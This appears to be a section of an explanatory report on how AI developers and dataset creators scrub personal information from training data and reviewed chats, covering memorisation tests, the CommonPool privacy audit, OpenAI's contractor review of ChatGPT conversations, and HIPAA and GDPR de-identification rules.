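Commercial developers publish far less about their training data. OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it excludes websites known to collect large amounts of personal data, filters text to reduce personal information and removes duplicates. It also trains its models to refuse requests for private details. It doesn't say which details the filters look for, whether they mask a detail or drop the page, or how much they miss.

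OpenAI also says that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. The weights contain no documents that anyone could open, but the company's own surprise-masking experiment showed that models can repeat private text. Readers may take OpenAI's sentence to mean that they can't.

Documents from the other large companies are also brief on this subject. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models mentions filters that remove websites likely to contain large amounts of personal information. Google's model cards for its open Gemma models mention automated filtering of "certain personal information". Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 mentions deduplication and classification as ways of cleaning data, but gives no rule for personal details.

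OpenAI may well filter more thoroughly than FineWeb's developers did, even though it describes its scrubbing only briefly. But outsiders can't check, and a company that tests its own models chooses which results to publish.

Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 tested whether the models reproduce personal information from their training data. Google gave the models 50 tokens from training documents and checked whether they continued with the next 50, exactly or nearly. It then ran its Sensitive Data Protection service over the reproduced text and found no personal information. The service is designed to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms, so finding none is stronger evidence than the same result from a weak detector. It includes Cloud DLP, the tool that removed "Ken Lay" from every Enron email in the test described earlier. Still, the service wouldn't detect combinations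 of indirect identifiers that could reveal who someone is, and an attacker could try many more prompts.

The Apertus developers planted passages from old books in the training text, each repeated between 1 and 128 times, to measure how well the model memorised them. They chose books because their main concern was copyrighted text, so the test is a poor guide to how well the model memorises phone numbers. They also reduced memorisation by not training the model to predict about 2% of tokens, which makes it harder for a model to learn a passage word for word. This could also reduce memorisation of personal details that the scrubbing patterns missed.

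### Auditing a released dataset

Outsiders can inspect a training set if its creators release it. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a collection of links to 12.8 billion web images with captions. People had downloaded it and its smaller versions more than two million times. CommonPool is for training models that handle images, but it comes from Common Crawl, the web archive that FineWeb also uses.

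The researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million samples. They extracted text from the images with character-recognition software, then searched that text and the captions using keywords and Presidio. Because many of Presidio's detections were false, they inspected flagged samples by hand. They found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences, birth certificates and social security numbers.

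They counted résumés more systematically:

| Stage | Images left |
|---|---|
| Matched a keyword such as "curriculum vitae" | 3,770 |
| Could still be downloaded | 3,634 |
| Legible and not obviously fake | 805 |
| Matched a real person's online profile on at least three details | 168 |

Scaling the 168 résumés up by a factor of 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 in the full collection, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 to allow for sampling error. The real total is probably much higher, because the last step excluded anyone without a public profile and the keyword search would have missed many documents. Some résumés gave home addresses, disabilities or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Many applicants had probably put the documents online themselves to find a job, not to train a model.

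CommonPool's main automatic privacy filter was for faces, so these résumés don't show how much a text scrubber misses. The creators used software to detect faces so that the download program can blur them. In their own test, the software found 90.5% of faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed real faces in at least 100 million images.

The detector seems to have done worse on the actual collection than in the creators' test. A smaller count covered 139 images that showed a face and came with a full name and a reference to the person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Of these, 119 (about 86%) had a face marked for blurring. The sample is small and unusual, so the difference could be chance, but text detectors also did worse when researchers moved them from benchmarks to real writing.

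The filter also introduced a risk. CommonPool includes the position of every detected face, and users can turn the blurring off, so anyone who wants to collect faces can use those positions to find them. A text scrubber that stores a list of sensitive spans beside the original text creates the same risk.

Taking a document down from the web may not remove it from such a collection. Hong and colleagues traced one social security number to a military document that someone had posted on social media under the name that appears in it. CommonPool linked to a copy of the image on a separate image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have broken the link.

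Audits of text corpora have been narrower. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used patterns to search ten training sets for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and estimated from samples what share of the matches were real. These estimates correct for false matches but not for items the patterns missed, and the search didn't cover names.

### Project Lily

Companies also rely on scrubbing when people review chatbot conversations. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly to make the chatbot flatter users less. The news site 404 Media had seen leaked internal documents and some of the conversations, which included sensitive personal information. The contractors didn't see usernames. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information before contractors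 see a conversation, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI said it scrubs text with a Privacy Filter model. Reviewers could also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, which sometimes showed what the user had used it for before and roughly where they lived.

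Neither article says how often personal details remained, so the case doesn't give a miss rate. It's also unclear how many of them the filter was meant to catch. OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version of Privacy Filter internally, which may cover more than the public version. If it has the same eight categories, none of which covers illnesses, a reviewer would read about Marta's Crohn's disease. The memory summary might add that she lives in the north of England and runs a choir. A contractor on another continent probably wouldn't recognise her from this, but the summary and conversation together reveal much more than the conversation alone.

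404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company didn't answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. Since at least June 2026, OpenAI's help pages have said that authorised staff and service providers may access content to improve its models unless the user has opted out, and have advised people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed. But in August, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* said that the company reduces the amount of personal information in training data and didn't mention human reviewers.

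Scrubbing also affects how long OpenAI keeps conversations. OpenAI says it erases deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. A phone number that the scrubber missed could therefore remain in a conversation classed as de-identified after the user deletes the chat.

Constantin reports that Anthropic also has people review conversations from users who switch the setting on, after removing account identifiers. Removing those identifiers alone would not remove a name that someone typed into the conversation. Google's Gemini shows users a notice that people review some saved chats.

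Meta contractors saw some personal details because the company allowed it. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) describes contractors who repeatedly came across phone numbers, email addresses and hobbies in conversations with the company's chatbot. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it deliberately limits what personal information contractors see but permits access to some of it in projects on personalising its AI.

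The public knows about Project Lily because somebody leaked documents to a reporter. Leaks from a model are even easier to overlook. If a chatbot gives Marta's number to a stranger, she won't see the conversation, and the stranger may assume the chatbot made it up. So a company with no reported leaks may have scrubbed its data well, or its leaks may have gone unnoticed.

### What the law requires

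HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has a test for health records that works largely as a checklist. The law covers healthcare providers, insurers and the businesses that handle records for them, so it would apply to an American clinic that treated Marta but not to a shop. If the clinic de-identifies its notes in one of two permitted ways, HIPAA no longer restricts how it uses them.

The method called Safe Harbor requires the clinic to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

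- names, places smaller than a state (with an exception for the first three digits of most postal codes), dates more precise than a year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, fingerprints and other biometric data, and full-face photographs
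- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify someone. A diagnosis isn't on the list, so "Crohn's disease" could normally stay in the notes.

Scrubbing alone can satisfy Safe Harbor only if it is almost perfect. The rule requires the clinic to remove the identifiers and makes no exception for a detector with 97% recall. A hospital note can contain hundreds of identifiers, so even a 0.1% miss rate would leave one in many notes. The last item on the list is also hard to detect automatically, since a phrase like "governor's wife" may be a unique characteristic without looking like an identifier.

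The alternative is expert determination, in which a qualified statistician or similar expert must conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is very small, and document the analysis. The expert considers other information the recipient could reasonably obtain. The expert can accept an imperfect detector if, for example, the clinic also limits who receives the notes. This method is stricter about indirect identifiers, because an expert who knew how often attackers could link scrubbed medical records might reject notes that had passed the checklist.

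Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A text is anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person it is about. Under Recital 26, this depends on factors such as the cost and time required and the available technology, rather than on a checklist. Marta's shop is in England, where the UK's version of the law uses a very similar definition.

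Text stripped of only names and numbers will often fail this test, because a town, an illness and a refund may be enough to identify someone. The test also gets harder to pass as technology improves. AI agents can now attempt an identification for a few dollars or less, so attacks that once took too much work to be likely may now count. Thoroughly rewriting the indirect identifiers could satisfy the GDPR for some texts, but the shop would need to show this with evidence from attacks, not just a recall figure.

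The GDPR also applies to personal data in public text. Hong and colleagues contrast this with California's privacy law, which excludes much of the information that people have made public themselves. A set of scraped web pages could therefore be largely unregulated in California but full of personal data under EU law.

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered comments that an EU agency had collected from shareholders and passed to a consultancy with codes in place of names. The court held that such data isn't automatically personal for every recipient, since a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But as Constantin explains, an organisation's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, and depends on what it knows. On this reasoning, OpenAI can't avoid the duty to tell European users about Project Lily by showing that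 the contractors couldn't identify them. This doesn't settle whether OpenAI's help page told them clearly enough.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar principle to the GDPR, so that information wouldn't count as personal for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person. This would make scrubbing more useful legally, mainly for companies that receive text from others rather than for the company that keeps the originals.

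Opinion 28/2024, which the European Data Protection Board adopted in December 2024, addresses whether a trained model's weights contain personal data. The board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous and said that regulators should decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that someone could extract the personal data of any individual in the training data directly from the model, or that ordinary or deliberate queries would produce it. As with scrubbed text, the assessment covers all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

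Scrubbing counts in a developer's favour under the opinion, which lists data preparation among the things regulators should examine. The others include training methods such as differential privacy, limits on outputs, and the model's resistance to attacks such as extraction, reconstruction and membership inference. Scrubbing alone would be enough if it made the training text truly anonymous, since the model would then have no personal data to learn. Otherwise the developer has to show that the model doesn't reveal the personal details left in the text. A low average leakage rate is not enough, because the standard applies to each person. If a detector always misses the name Adomite and the model can be made to produce that customer's phone number, the model isn't anonymous, even if nobody else's details leak.
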